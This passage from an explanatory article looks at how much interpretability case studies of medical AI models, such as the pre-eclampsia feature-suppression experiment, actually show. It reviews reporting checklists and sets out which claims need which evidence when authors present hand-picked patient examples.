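When they then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. General damage to the model could also have changed the answer, but would have been less likely to produce a sensible question about the other candidate diagnosis.

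Lindsey and colleagues say that the process "mirrors clinical diagnostic thinking". The DT-BEHRT paper uses very similar wording, but Lindsey and colleagues have much better evidence for the claim because their experiment could have failed. They also tried to choose their cases before running such experiments, and they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. This makes it less likely that they selected the case because the experiment had worked.

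"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its cases as "existence proofs" and calls the medical diagnosis case a simple example with textbook symptoms. It reports a success rate of about a quarter, but that rate covers all the prompts tried, so it doesn't show how often the method works on medical questions.

The case isn't evidence of reasoning over time, because it describes a patient at a single moment. One of the researchers' three other medical examples does include change over time. A 45-year-old man has had worsening fatigue and breathlessness for a month, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. The researchers found active features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), but said it wasn't clear whether the model was weighing how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. They report no suppression experiments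 for these three examples.

### What makes a claim testable

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three standards for claims about how a model works. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that repeated runs and slightly altered inputs lead to the same finding. It should also be predictive, specifying what the model will do in untested conditions.

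They rate four families of methods against three standards. No family meets all three, and attention meets none. That rating seems fair when developers only describe a heat map, but they can also make a testable claim from attention weights by predicting what will happen when they remove the visits with the most attention.

An example in the paper shows how a claim can fit all the available data and still be wrong. Suppose every man in a translation model's training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A component that becomes active for male doctors could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data can show which. To find out, researchers need a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man.

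When a patient's creatinine has recently risen to a high level, a model may be responding to the rise or only to the latest value. A counterfactual edit that tests which one matters has to remove the rise while keeping the latest value.

Lee and colleagues also warn that suppressing or boosting the same feature can have different effects on similar inputs. They cite work in which a feature linked to refusing requests was found in chat conversations but didn't carry over to ordinary web text. The pre-eclampsia experiment is falsifiable, but one prompt can't show that the finding is reproducible. Repeating it with 50 varied descriptions of pre-eclampsia would be a good next step.

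### Do reporting standards cover displayed patients?

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main checklist of what papers on clinical prediction models should report. Its 27 main items include the eligibility criteria and the flow of patients through the study, but none covers model explanations or how authors choose the patients they display. Researchers can therefore follow the checklist by accounting for thousands of test patients, without explaining how they chose the two shown in a figure.

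*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to language models, but its checklist doesn't cover the choice of displayed cases either. Under the closest item, abstracts should specify "any selective use of data". Another item covers the qualifications of people who rate outputs and how well they agree, which would help readers judge a clinician review. A panel is due to consider changes to the guideline every three months, so adding an item on displayed cases should be fairly easy.

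In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) argue that TRIPOD+AI doesn't fully cover explanations. One of their 14 checklist items encourages authors to report informative relationships between explanations and patients' trajectories, but none covers how authors choose those patients. The checklist could therefore encourage case studies without making them more reliable. The item on the correctness of explanations also partly measures plausibility, because it treats agreement with known clinical causes as a reason for trust. A more useful item involves comparing the main contributors to right and wrong predictions, which could reveal that a model highlights the same past heart diagnoses in both.

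In *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out principles that would also work well for patients shown as examples. They want authors to replace vague descriptions such as "patients diagnosed with diabetes" with exact rules, such as at least two codes from a published list. They recommend blinded evaluation by several clinicians where possible, and say that authors shouldn't use a model's chain of thought to interpret how it works. Readers could judge a case properly if authors described how they chose patients for a figure as precisely as how they chose patients for the study.

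Authors who don't want to draw patients at random can use another fixed rule. They could show the five patients with the model's most confident correct predictions, the five with its most confident wrong predictions, and the five with its least confident predictions.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table lists some common wordings and the minimum evidence needed to support each. The random samples should include patients for whom the model's prediction was wrong.

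| Wording | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This case illustrates the model's output" | An accurate display, a statement of how the authors chose the patient, and no conclusion about how the model reasons |
| "The model can respond to the order of visits" | One patient whose prediction changes clearly when the visits are reordered, but not after neutral edits |
| "The model gave this score because creatinine rose" | An edit that removes the rise but keeps the latest value, and changes this patient's score as the authors predicted |
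| "Clinicians find the explanations convincing" | Blinded review of a random sample, with decoys |
| "The model uses prior visits" | Predictions that change across a random sample when the authors delete earlier visits |
| "The model predicts better because it knows the order of visits" | Higher accuracy than the same architecture trained on shuffled visits, over several training runs |
| "The model follows kidney function over time" | Edits to the history in a random sample, with the latest value fixed, the expected directions stated beforehand, and neutral edits for comparison |
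| "The model reasons longitudinally" | Evidence for all four claims (earlier visits, their order, the time between them, and the right response to change), limited to the diseases and outcomes tested |

Authors who show hand-picked patients can adapt the following statement, in which the numbers are invented. If they didn't count the displays they looked at, they should say so.

> We chose the two patients in this figure by hand because their displays were clear. We looked at displays for 84 of the 1,912 test patients with three or more visits, and considered only patients whose outcome the model predicted correctly. Both displays come from the first of five training runs and use integrated gradients, the only attribution method we tried. We knew both outcomes when we wrote the account. In a separate random sample of 60 patients, 23 displays met a criterion we had set in advance, and the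 appendix shows all 60. We have not tested whether changing the highlighted entries would change either prediction. These patients illustrate the model's output and are not evidence that it reasons over time.
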